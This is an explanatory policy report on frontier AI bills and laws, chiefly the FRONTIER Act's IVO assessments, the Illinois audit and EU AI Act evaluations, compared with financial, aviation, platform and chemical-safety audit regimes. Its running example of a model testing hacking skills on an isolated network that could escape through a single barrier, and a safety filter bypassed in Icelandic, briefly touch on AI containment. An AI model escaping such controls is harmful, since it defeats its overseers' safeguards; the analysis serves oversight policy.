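The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this standard as the "benchmark for IVO assessment", so it applies mainly to how an assessor judges a very large developer. The bill doesn't directly order developers to meet the standard, but the standard would still be influential because the IVO must recommend the corrective actions needed to meet it.

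The standard compares the model's total benefits with its total remaining risk. In effect, it applies the Hand formula to a single precaution, withholding the model altogether. The burden of that precaution is the loss of the model's benefits, and it would avert all of the catastrophic risk. If the benefits are larger, the developer may release the model without adding further safeguards, even ones whose burden is smaller than the expected harm they would prevent.

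A more useful model can therefore be more dangerous and still pass. If a model produced benefits of $50 billion a year and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the model could pass with almost 5,000 expected deaths a year. The tiers require more checking of the largest developers, but these companies probably have the most useful models, so the risk standard may allow them to impose more risk.

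The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or who should estimate them. A developer could include its profits, the time its customers save, and perhaps cures the model might one day help discover. The developer knows most about these benefits and has a strong incentive to estimate them optimistically. An IVO with expertise in biological weapons or computer security may not be able to tell whether $500 million is a better estimate than $5 billion.

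The word "ensure" could make the standard stricter. If an IVO thinks a disaster is unlikely but can't rule out that it's much more likely, it could decide that the safeguards don't *ensure* that the benefits outweigh the risk. The bill doesn't specify how confident an IVO has to be, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### One safeguard under three standards

Suppose a model produces benefits worth $500 million a year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of carrying out a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the attack would cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. For $8 million a year, the developer could buy a safeguard that halves the chance of an attack, which would avert $5 million of expected harm a year.

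The Hand formula doesn't require the safeguard, because it costs $8 million and would prevent $5 million in expected harm. The gross disproportion test with a factor of 3 does require it, because the developer would have to spend up to $15 million. The FRONTIER test, read literally, doesn't require it, because the model's benefits are already fifty times its expected harm.

The table shows the effect of changing the cost or the probability. If the FRONTIER test does not require the safeguard, the model passes without it.

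| Yearly chance of the attack | Yearly cost of the safeguard | Expected harm averted | Hand formula | Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | FRONTIER test, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 million | $5 million | Not required | Required | Not required |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 million | $5 million | Required | Required | Not required |
| 1 in 100 | $8 million | $50 million | Required | Required | Not required |
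| 1 in 100 | $3 million | $50 million | Required | Required | Not required |
| 1 in 15 | $8 million | $333 million | Required | Required | Required |

At a cost of $3 million, the safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the FRONTIER test still lets the developer decline it. That remains true even if the attack is ten times as likely, because the expected harm rises only to $100 million, well below the $500 million of benefits.

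The Hand formula requires the $8 million safeguard when the yearly chance of the attack is above 1 in 625. Gross disproportion with a factor of 3 requires it when the chance is above about 1 in 1,900. The FRONTIER test requires some further mitigation only once the chance reaches 1 in 20, when the expected harm equals the benefits. At 1 in 10 or higher, this safeguard wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to reduce the risk further or withhold the model.

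Regulators might not adopt the literal reading. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for IVO assessments, and could perhaps use them to require cheap safeguards. The bill also requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates widely accepted best practices. If most developers used the $3 million safeguard, an IVO could criticise a framework that left it out. But a developer would have a good argument that the IVO can't call the safeguard "necessary" for acceptable mitigation when the benefits already outweigh the risk.

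Congress could fix this by adding a second condition. A model's benefits would have to outweigh its remaining risk, and the developer would also have to take every further precaution whose burden was reasonable compared with the harm it would avert. Congress would still have to choose between the Hand formula and a stricter test.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone knows the probability of the attack. In practice, one expert might estimate it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Both the Hand formula and gross disproportion would require the $8 million safeguard at the first estimate, and neither would at the second. The result could then depend on the burden of proof, which is on the injured person in a negligence case and on the company under British safety law.

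It also leaves out any fixed limit on risk. Even with the safeguard, the yearly chance of an attack would be 1 in 2,000, well above HSE's 1-in-5,000 limit for a disaster at a major industrial site. If a legislature adopted a similar limit, the developer would have to do much more than any of the three tests in the table requires.

The calculation doesn't account for who benefits and who dies. Customers and shareholders might receive most of the $500 million, while the attack kills patients in a hospital that never bought the model. This counts the same as a risk that customers accept for themselves. The calculation also gives 1,000 deaths in one attack the same weight as 1,000 separate deaths, although people may reasonably worry more about a disaster that destroys a whole community.

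The $500 million may be too high as well, because it is the model's value compared with having no AI model. Suppose customers could switch to a much safer competitor and lose only $4 million a year in value. The more dangerous model then adds $4 million of benefits, which is less than its $10 million of expected harm. It would fail a test that compared it with the available alternatives, but the FRONTIER Act refers to the model's anticipated benefits and doesn't say that the assessor should subtract what a competitor could provide.

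## What do AI laws and bills make of an auditor's findings?

None of the frontier AI laws described so far forces a developer to carry out a private auditor's recommendation. Illinois will make developers publish the auditor's report. The FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers respond to it, and would let the government turn a recommendation into an order in an emergency.

| Law or bill | What the outsider examines | Who receives the findings | What the developer must do next | Legal force |
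|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Whether the developer follows its framework | The developer, then two state authorities and the public | Publish within 30 days | Publication |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The same, plus the developer's internal controls | The developer, then federal and state authorities and the public | Publish within 30 days | Publication |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | The developer and the Commerce Department together, then the public | Answer within 14 days and publish within 30 | Written answer and publication |
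| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Compliance or systemic risk | The European Commission | Nothing, until the Commission requests measures | None for the finding, but the Commission's request is binding |

### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires a developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification, because developers mostly report on their own compliance under the other laws.

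Under the new audit requirement, the auditor checks only the developer's compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls the requirement an audit of AI models, which makes it sound broader than it is.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor that summarises the Act for its customers, the developer must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. LegiScan's summary of the bill in *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on access, reporting, retention and publication, but no duty to follow the auditor's recommendations.

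Suppose the auditor finds that a developer tested a model for four days after promising twenty in its framework. The developer has broken its framework, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The Attorney General can use the finding as a lead but must still prove the violation. If the auditor also recommends giving a safety manager the power to block releases, the developer can publish that recommendation without following it. The audit does not cover whether twenty days is long enough.

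The audit may also come too late to affect a release. A developer could release a model in February 2028, receive the auditor's report in December and publish the report in January 2029. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. A yearly audit is probably more useful for finding bad habits, such as a manager regularly overruling the safety team, than for stopping one dangerous release.

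### Where nobody has to hire an auditor

California and New York require a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but they don't require it to commit to an audit. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required a yearly third-party audit of compliance, but lawmakers removed that clause.

California's AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it. That might make auditors' findings more credible, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to act on them. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 is also limited in what it can require of developers, because a governor can direct state agencies by order but generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies.

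The only federal commitment so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is legally unenforceable. If a signatory's auditor recommended delaying a model, the company could still release it without breaking the law.

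The Accord might still affect a later lawsuit. Directors who have read an auditor's written warning can't easily claim that nobody told them about the danger. A company that promised to hire an auditor and never did might also face a deception case from the FTC.

### How a finding becomes binding in Europe

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request access to the model, including the source code.

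The experts' conclusions don't bind the provider, but the Commission can act on them under Article 93. It can request that the provider reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses these requests.

The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider. Suppose an expert finds that a model's safety filter fails when users write in Icelandic, and recommends blocking questions about dangerous biology in that language. If the provider offers to do this within a month, the Commission can make the commitment binding and close the matter. The provider must then carry out a recommendation that had no legal force when the expert wrote it. Unlike adoption by default, this requires a decision from the Commission. Without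 one, the provider doesn't have to act on the recommendation.

Providers that have signed the Code of Practice also use independent evaluators in most cases and send the evaluators' reports to the Commission. The Commission may therefore learn of an evaluator's concerns even if it never orders an evaluation of its own.

### How well supported is the finding?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much they can rely on an audit's conclusion. Without such levels, an auditor who spent a week reading documents and one who spent a year inside the company could both write that a developer's test network is secure, and readers might not know how much scrutiny was behind each statement.

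At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside evaluators do today. For example, the auditor of a test network might read the network plans and try a few ways out of it. The auditor could then conclude that those attempts failed, assuming the developer had provided accurate plans.

At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines both the system and how the company works. It might compare the plans with activity logs and interview the engineers to determine whether the company's practices matched its claims during the audit. Level 3 requires deeper access and stronger checks, so the auditor relies less on the company's word. At level 4, the checks are continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, who would need to be confident that there was no second, hidden network. Brundage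 and colleagues intend level 4 evidence to be strong enough for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

A weak audit can be useful, but it is a poor basis for ordering a model's suspension. Suppose 10 out of every 100 frontier models have a serious flaw. A quick audit detects 7 of the 10 but also reports a flaw in 18 of the 90 sound models. If the government suspended every model in which this audit reported a flaw, it would suspend 18 sound models along with 7 flawed ones and miss the other 3. If a deeper audit detected 9 of the flawed models and wrongly reported a flaw in only 2 sound ones, 9 of the 11 suspensions would be justified.

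These figures are invented, and the right response also depends on the harm. A 7-in-25 chance that a model could help start a pandemic would easily justify another week of testing. It would be a weaker reason for a months-long withdrawal of a product that hospitals use daily. So a law could let a preliminary finding trigger a short delay but require better evidence for a long one.

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

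The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit resembles Illinois's, but it applies to any developer in the Act's middle tier or above. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes, but the developer doesn't have to respond to these recommendations.

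"Substantially complied" is a looser test than the developer's own duty to comply. A developer that promised twenty days of testing and did nineteen might get a favourable audit report and still owe a penalty for falling one day short.

The bill prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents only on the premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information from leaking. They also make a long technical record harder to check, so the auditor may not be able to support as strong a conclusion.

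### A finding under section 5, day by day

The adequacy assessment in section 5 has more legal force. It applies only to very large developers, whose independent verification organization (IVO) must report at least every six months.

Suppose such a developer tests its models' hacking skills on an isolated network. The IVO finds that the network relies on a single barrier, so one undiscovered flaw could let a model reach the internet. It recommends adding a second, independent barrier and pausing the hacking tests until that barrier is ready, which would take two months. The developer would rather keep testing and have staff monitor the tests.

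| Latest day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | IVO | Sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time |
| 14 | Developer | Tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do to implement the recommendations |
| 21 | IVO | Gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 30 | Developer | Sends the Under Secretary a further report, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the original report |

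On day 14, the developer writes that it will continue the tests but have staff watch every one. On day 21, the IVO replies that this is inadequate because a model can act faster than a person can notice and respond. The Under Secretary receives the IVO's opinion by day 30.

Section 5 requires the developer to describe its actions but not to explain why it refused, so the duty is weaker than a comply-or-explain rule. The written response goes only to the IVO unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation. Commerce could therefore learn that the IVO considered the response inadequate without seeing the response, although Commerce could ask for the supporting materials.

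The public learns even less, because the developer has to publish the original report, with redactions, but can keep its answer and the IVO's later opinion private. Assessment materials that Commerce receives are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the exemption probably covers the opinion too. So a customer reading the developer's website might learn about the single barrier without learning that the developer had declined to add another.

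### Can the developer refuse?

It isn't entirely clear whether the developer in this example has broken the law. Section 5 allows a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating any of seven listed subsections, which together require a developer to retain an IVO, give it access, answer its reports on time, obtain extra assessments when the Under Secretary asks and publish the results. A developer can also be penalized for a material misstatement or omission in the report it sends to Commerce on day 30.

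No item on the list plainly covers declining a recommendation. The developer answered on time and truthfully described what it would do, so it has a good argument that it complied. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, supports this reading. It describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and its account of section 5 mentions no duty to carry out corrective actions.

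Other parts of the bill suggest that some corrective actions are compulsory. Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". An organisation applying to be an IVO must propose a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, which sounds stronger than recommending it. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations". The Under Secretary might use these provisions to issue a rule requiring developers to fix any weakness an IVO rates as severe. Because section 5(b) is on the penalty list, the Attorney General could argue that a developer that refuses has violated that section.

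These points have good answers. Section 3(c) is about licensing and overseeing IVOs, and developers have no licence to lose, so the rule on mandatory corrective action may require an IVO to fix its own failings or lose its licence. The sentence in section 5(b) extends the section's other obligations to models that a developer uses internally. The only one of those obligations that the section clearly places on developers is to describe what they will do.

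But Congress may not have drafted the penalty list carefully enough for its omissions to mean much. One of the seven subsections on the list lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, so a developer can't violate it. The list also leaves out the duty to keep records for five years, which a developer could easily violate.

The advisory reading still seems more plausible. A court would probably expect clearer wording before letting one private company bind another at a cost of up to $1 million a day. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts don't have to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so the Under Secretary couldn't settle the question by choosing the reading that gives recommendations legal force. If a court accepted that reading, how much force a recommendation had would depend on the rules. The rules might let developers refuse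 only for certain reasons, or make recommendations binding after a deadline unless the developer won an appeal.

A developer can make a recommendation binding on itself by writing it into its framework, because the Act requires developers to follow their frameworks. A developer that added the second barrier this way could later remove it, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

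### Why an IVO might recommend too much

The bill gives IVOs a reason to recommend more than they think is necessary. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model the IVO verified fails the Act's risk standard. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't implement them.

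Suppose an IVO's licence earns it $20 million a year, and the IVO thinks one more recommendation has a 1% chance of saving the licence. The recommendation is then worth about $200,000 a year to the IVO and takes perhaps a day's work. The developer might have to spend $30 million to follow it, but the IVO pays none of that. IVOs are also mostly immune from damages claims, so losing the licence may be their biggest financial worry.

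The exception protects an IVO only if the developer declines its advice. If the developer builds the second barrier and a model still escapes, the IVO can't say its advice was ignored. An IVO worried about its licence might therefore add a recommendation so demanding that the developer is almost certain to refuse, such as permanently ending all hacking tests. If a later test went wrong, the IVO could point to that recommendation.

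Some parts of the bill work against this. The report should contain only corrective actions "necessary" to reach an acceptable level of risk, and the risk standard is fairly lenient. The Under Secretary must also approve the IVO's methods before licensing it. The developer chooses and presumably pays its IVO, so an IVO known for long lists of expensive demands might lose customers. But this could also encourage IVOs to ask for too little.

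It is hard to know which pressure would be stronger. If over-recommending became common, developers would have trouble telling serious warnings from defensive ones, and Commerce would learn less about a developer from its refusal to follow a recommendation. A regulation could require IVOs to rank their recommendations and state how much each would reduce the risk, which would help readers of a long report find the most important ones.

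### When the risk changes

The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, that its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told Commerce has become inaccurate or misleading.

Suppose that on day 60 the developer updates its model, and the IVO concludes that the new version could get through the second barrier as well. The IVO has to report this to the developer and the Under Secretary by day 67. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the developer responds on day 74, the IVO gives its opinion on day 81, and Commerce receives both the response and the opinion by day 88. A developer's response to a regular report does not go to Commerce. The public may not hear about any of this, because the publication rule covers only regular reports.

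The Under Secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer has carried out an earlier recommendation. This could put pressure on the developer, since each assessment takes staff time and creates another record of its refusal. But the Under Secretary can't order the developer to build the barrier.

If the IVO decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this could cover a great many cases, because a catastrophic risk is already defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, and such a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add a further requirement, and a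 court would probably agree, especially since the heading of section 8 refers to emergency orders. But the wording still leaves room for a dispute when there is little time to resolve it.

### Section 8 emergency orders

An emergency order can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model, and it can apply only while particular safeguards are missing. For example, the Secretary could prohibit hacking tests until the developer has built a second barrier. The IVO's recommendation would then have legal force, but only because the Secretary adopted it, and the Secretary could choose a different remedy or none.

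The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there's no time. The order takes effect when the developer is served and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

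These deadlines are tight. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the provisional order expires five days later. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and must explain the facts and reasons in a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The force of an order therefore roughly matches the strength of the evidence, since a preliminary judgement can stop a model for a few weeks but not indefinitely.

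Except on constitutional grounds, a developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order is issued. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside the final order if, for example, it is arbitrary or unlawful. A developer that obeys a mistaken provisional order could therefore lose 45 days of work before any judge looks at the evidence. Wilfully violating an order is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

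Developers can't avoid an order by renaming the model. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, the order also covers modified versions and any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs. Such a "student" model could be covered even if its own training used too little computing power to make it a frontier model.

Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the process it sets out. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued for something like this in June when it discussed an earlier draft of the legislation. It objected that existing powers of doubtful legality, which were not designed for frontier AI, give the affected company no due process.

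### The gap before an emergency

In the example, the IVO told the developer on day 21 that its response was inadequate. From then until the risk becomes imminent, the government can ask for more information and assessments, and it can sue if the developer breaks one of the Act's other rules. But on the advisory reading, it can't make the developer add a barrier.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to fill this gap. It wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that officials can push companies to fix identified weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Because Fathom has an interest in the success of the IVO system, its criticism of the bill is more informative than its praise. Its statement doesn't specify the tools, but one possibility is an order to fix a specific weakness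 by a deadline, with a hearing if the developer objects.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with others from the same package in time for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Rep. Sam Liccardo told Saxena that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

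The two sponsors now seem to disagree about the text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't yet agreed to her changes. Her version would also require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to do most of the work of building its successors.

The outcome also affects Illinois, because the July text would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. The clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to hire their first federal compliance auditor. If the next Congress passed the July text in the middle of 2027,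 it could block the Illinois audits due in 2028, and federal audits would not have to begin until several months after the Illinois ones had been due.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would instead preserve more protective state laws. It is unclear whether the Illinois audit would count as more protective. It checks much the same thing as the federal compliance audit, but it would cover a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent too little on AI to reach the federal bill's middle tier. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad federal preemption, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

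## How do other laws make companies disclose or answer outside findings?

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI developers answer an auditor's recommendations, but it is still a bill, so nobody knows how developers would respond. Under older laws, American companies have published their auditors' criticisms of their accounting controls for two decades, and chemical plants have had to document their responses to safety recommendations since 1992. Some of these laws only require a company to publish a problem, while the strictest requires it to act on the advice.

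### Publishing weak financial controls

Internal controls are procedures that help a company make sure its staff follow its policies, according to *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. For example, a company might require two managers to approve every payment above $10,000. An AI developer's safety framework contains similar rules, such as who must approve a release.

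Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and the company's accounting firm to attest to that assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws that create a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught. If the auditor finds one, it must report that the controls are ineffective. Managers must also disclose any material weakness in their own report, according to the textbook chapter *Disclosure of Internal Controls*.

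Section 404 doesn't require the company to fix the weakness. Another securities law requires companies to maintain adequate accounting controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seldom brings a case over an unfixed weakness alone. In 2019 it charged four companies that had reported weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row. The largest penalty was $200,000.

Most companies seem to fix their weaknesses anyway. About one in six received an adverse report in the first year of these audits, and by 2010 the share had fallen to a few per cent. Accounting researchers have generally found that most companies report a fix within a year or two. In a 2012 study, Jacqueline Hammersley, Linda Myers and Jian Zhou found that companies with widespread problems were less likely to fix them. Companies that didn't fix their weaknesses paid higher audit fees, lost their auditors more often and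 found it more expensive to borrow. So much of the pressure to fix weaknesses comes from investors, lenders and auditors rather than from section 404.

But fewer reported weaknesses may also mean that auditors and managers are missing them. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of poor controls, and found that only a minority had admitted the weakness at the time. In a later paper with Biyu Wu, they found that companies that had admitted it were more likely to face class-action lawsuits after the correction than those that hadn't, perhaps because managers who had admitted a weakness couldn't claim ignorance of it. A disclosure rule can therefore leave honest companies worse off than careless or dishonest ones, unless somebody also penalizes silence.

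The audit requirement doesn't cover every public company. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes, lists exemptions for newer "emerging growth" companies and for those below the SEC's size thresholds. Critics had complained that the audits cost smaller companies too much.

### Answering accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It can recommend safety measures but can't order anyone to adopt them. Section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (official text on GovInfo) requires the Secretary of Transportation to give the Board a formal written response to each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary may adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it, or refuse it, according to PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*.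 The response must include a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses.

This duty falls on the regulator, not on the airlines or manufacturers that would have to pay for the changes. The NTSB also sends recommendations directly to companies, but section 1135 doesn't require those companies to reply.

The NTSB says that recipients of all kinds have acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a high rate for advice without legal force, though the Board itself decides what counts as favourable and accepts suitable alternatives. A new paragraph in a training manual also counts as much in this figure as an expensive change to thousands of aircraft, and regulators probably refuse the expensive changes most often.

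One such refusal came before the crash of ValuJet Flight 592. In 1988 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, which landed safely. Holds of that type had no smoke detectors or extinguishers, because their designers expected a fire to use up the available air and go out. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, require both. The FAA studied the idea for several years and declined, concluding that the cost outweighed the benefit. In May 1996, oxygen generators that a contractor had wrongly sent as cargo started a fire in the ValuJet plane's hold and fed it oxygen. The plane crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require detectors and extinguishers as a probable cause.

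The FAA's calculation may have been reasonable at the time despite the crash, because unlikely events happen. But the written refusal let investigators compare the agency's reasons with the result, and the FAA issued the requirement less than two years later. The reply procedure kept a good argument for the precaution on record, but it couldn't make the FAA adopt the precaution in time.

Even a duty to reply may need enforcement. In 2002 Congress required the Secretary and the pipeline safety regulators to "fully comply" with section 1135 to ensure "timely responsiveness" (text on GovInfo), which suggests that they had been slow to answer.

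### Platforms that must comply or explain

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) similarly requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the audit covers both the Act's own obligations and any commitments the platform has made under voluntary codes of conduct. For each one, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and normally recommends improvements for either of the last two.

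Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 37(6), which governs how a platform must respond to audit recommendations. The platform must "take due account" of them and, within one month, adopt an audit implementation report describing the steps it will take. If it doesn't implement a recommendation, the report must explain why and set out any alternative measures it has taken to fix the problem. Another regulation, available on EUR-Lex, provides a template for the report.

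A platform doesn't have to follow an auditor's recommendation, but it usually still has to meet the legal obligation behind it. Suppose an auditor finds that a platform ignores reports of illegal content and recommends hiring more reviewers. The platform can comply with Article 37(6) by explaining why it prefers better software. If the software doesn't work, the European Commission can still fine the platform for ignoring the reports. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

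The second round of audit reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall conclusions among 23 services and only one fully positive report. KPMG itself audits some of these platforms. A single negative conclusion normally makes the whole report negative, so these results sound worse than they are. For individual obligations, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. The share that wasn't fully positive fell from 28% to 21% in a year.

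The actual improvement was probably smaller. KPMG's percentages exclude the obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion, some of which were among the most disputed.

### What Google did with 47 findings

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers five services, including YouTube and Google Search. The accounting firm EY examined 352 obligations across them and reached 47 conclusions that weren't fully positive. The report gives enough detail to work out what had happened to each group of these conclusions.

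| Status when Google reported | Negative | Positive with comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed during the audit | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Fixed afterwards | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Not yet finished | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 21 | 26 | 47 |

Nine of the eleven negative findings that Google fixed during the audit dated from the previous year's audit. EY marked them as negative again because Google hadn't fixed them before the new audit period began. The yearly audit therefore seems to make Google return to unfinished work. Meta (2024) similarly said that it had already dealt with two findings from its first audit and was working on the other three.

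Google's main responses to EY's recommendations contain no outright refusals, but some of its answers are hard to classify. For example, EY found that YouTube's button for reporting illegal content didn't work on some desktop pages for people without a YouTube channel, and recommended that YouTube consider fixing it. YouTube replied that it would determine whether any change was "necessary and appropriate", since these users could fill in a web form instead. EY also found that YouTube hadn't published 23 of its policies in two of the EU's official languages. Google promised to "assess those policies" and make changes if necessary. Because neither answer is a refusal, Google didn't include the full justification that a refusal requires.

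EY's recommendations were also fairly easy for Google to accept. On Google's risk assessments and risk reduction, EY recommended clearer explanations of scores, better templates, changes to the wording of risk statements and more detailed tracking of deadlines. It didn't recommend, for example, that YouTube change how it selects the next video. A company can have a high acceptance rate if its auditor never recommends anything it would strongly oppose.

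Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces this partly to the standards auditors used in the first round. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. It mostly copied the text of each obligation into its report and added Meta's own definition where there was one. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's definition started at seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case where EY told Meta that its interpretation was too lenient. Zornetta points out that financial auditors rely on standards their profession has developed over decades, while platform auditors have had to start without any.

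### How X changed its auditor

A platform can withhold evidence from its auditor, as X, formerly Twitter, did. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X told its first auditor, FTI Consulting, that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. It also criticised X for treating its policy of limiting the reach of borderline posts only as a safeguard, without considering that leaving the posts online might create risks.

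X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties. It said that the Commission was already investigating the same matters, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. Then it hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit.

BDO followed guidance from an industry group and gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. According to X (2025), this left ten obligations without a conclusion, including the main duties on systemic risk. BDO rated several others "positive with comments" only because the events that would trigger them hadn't occurred. It made no recommendations, so most of X's implementation report reads "not applicable".

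In 2025, Google had accepted most of its auditor's recommendations and X had none to answer, so a count of refusals would make the two companies look equally cooperative.

Auditors have a reason to stay silent during an investigation, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen, and a client or investor might blame them if it later contradicts their conclusions. But Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip the obligations under investigation, and FTI's report shows that they can reach a conclusion on the evidence available. When auditors skip these obligations, the public gets no audit of the matters that worried the regulator most.

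The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for poor advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, according to Compact. It was still investigating X's treatment of systemic risk when Albert wrote. As far as the public record shows, refusing FTI's recommendations had not yet led to a penalty.

### Chemical plants with a short list of excuses

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. OSHA (2026) says the standard relies on documented management controls instead of specific engineering requirements. In this respect it resembles the framework duty in the American AI laws.

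A plant must have a team study what could go wrong with each process and update the study at least every five years. The employer must address the team's recommendations promptly, document how it resolved each one, and finish any work they require as soon as possible. It must also audit its own compliance at least every three years, document an appropriate response to each finding, and record that it has corrected the deficiencies. The auditors can be the plant's own employees.

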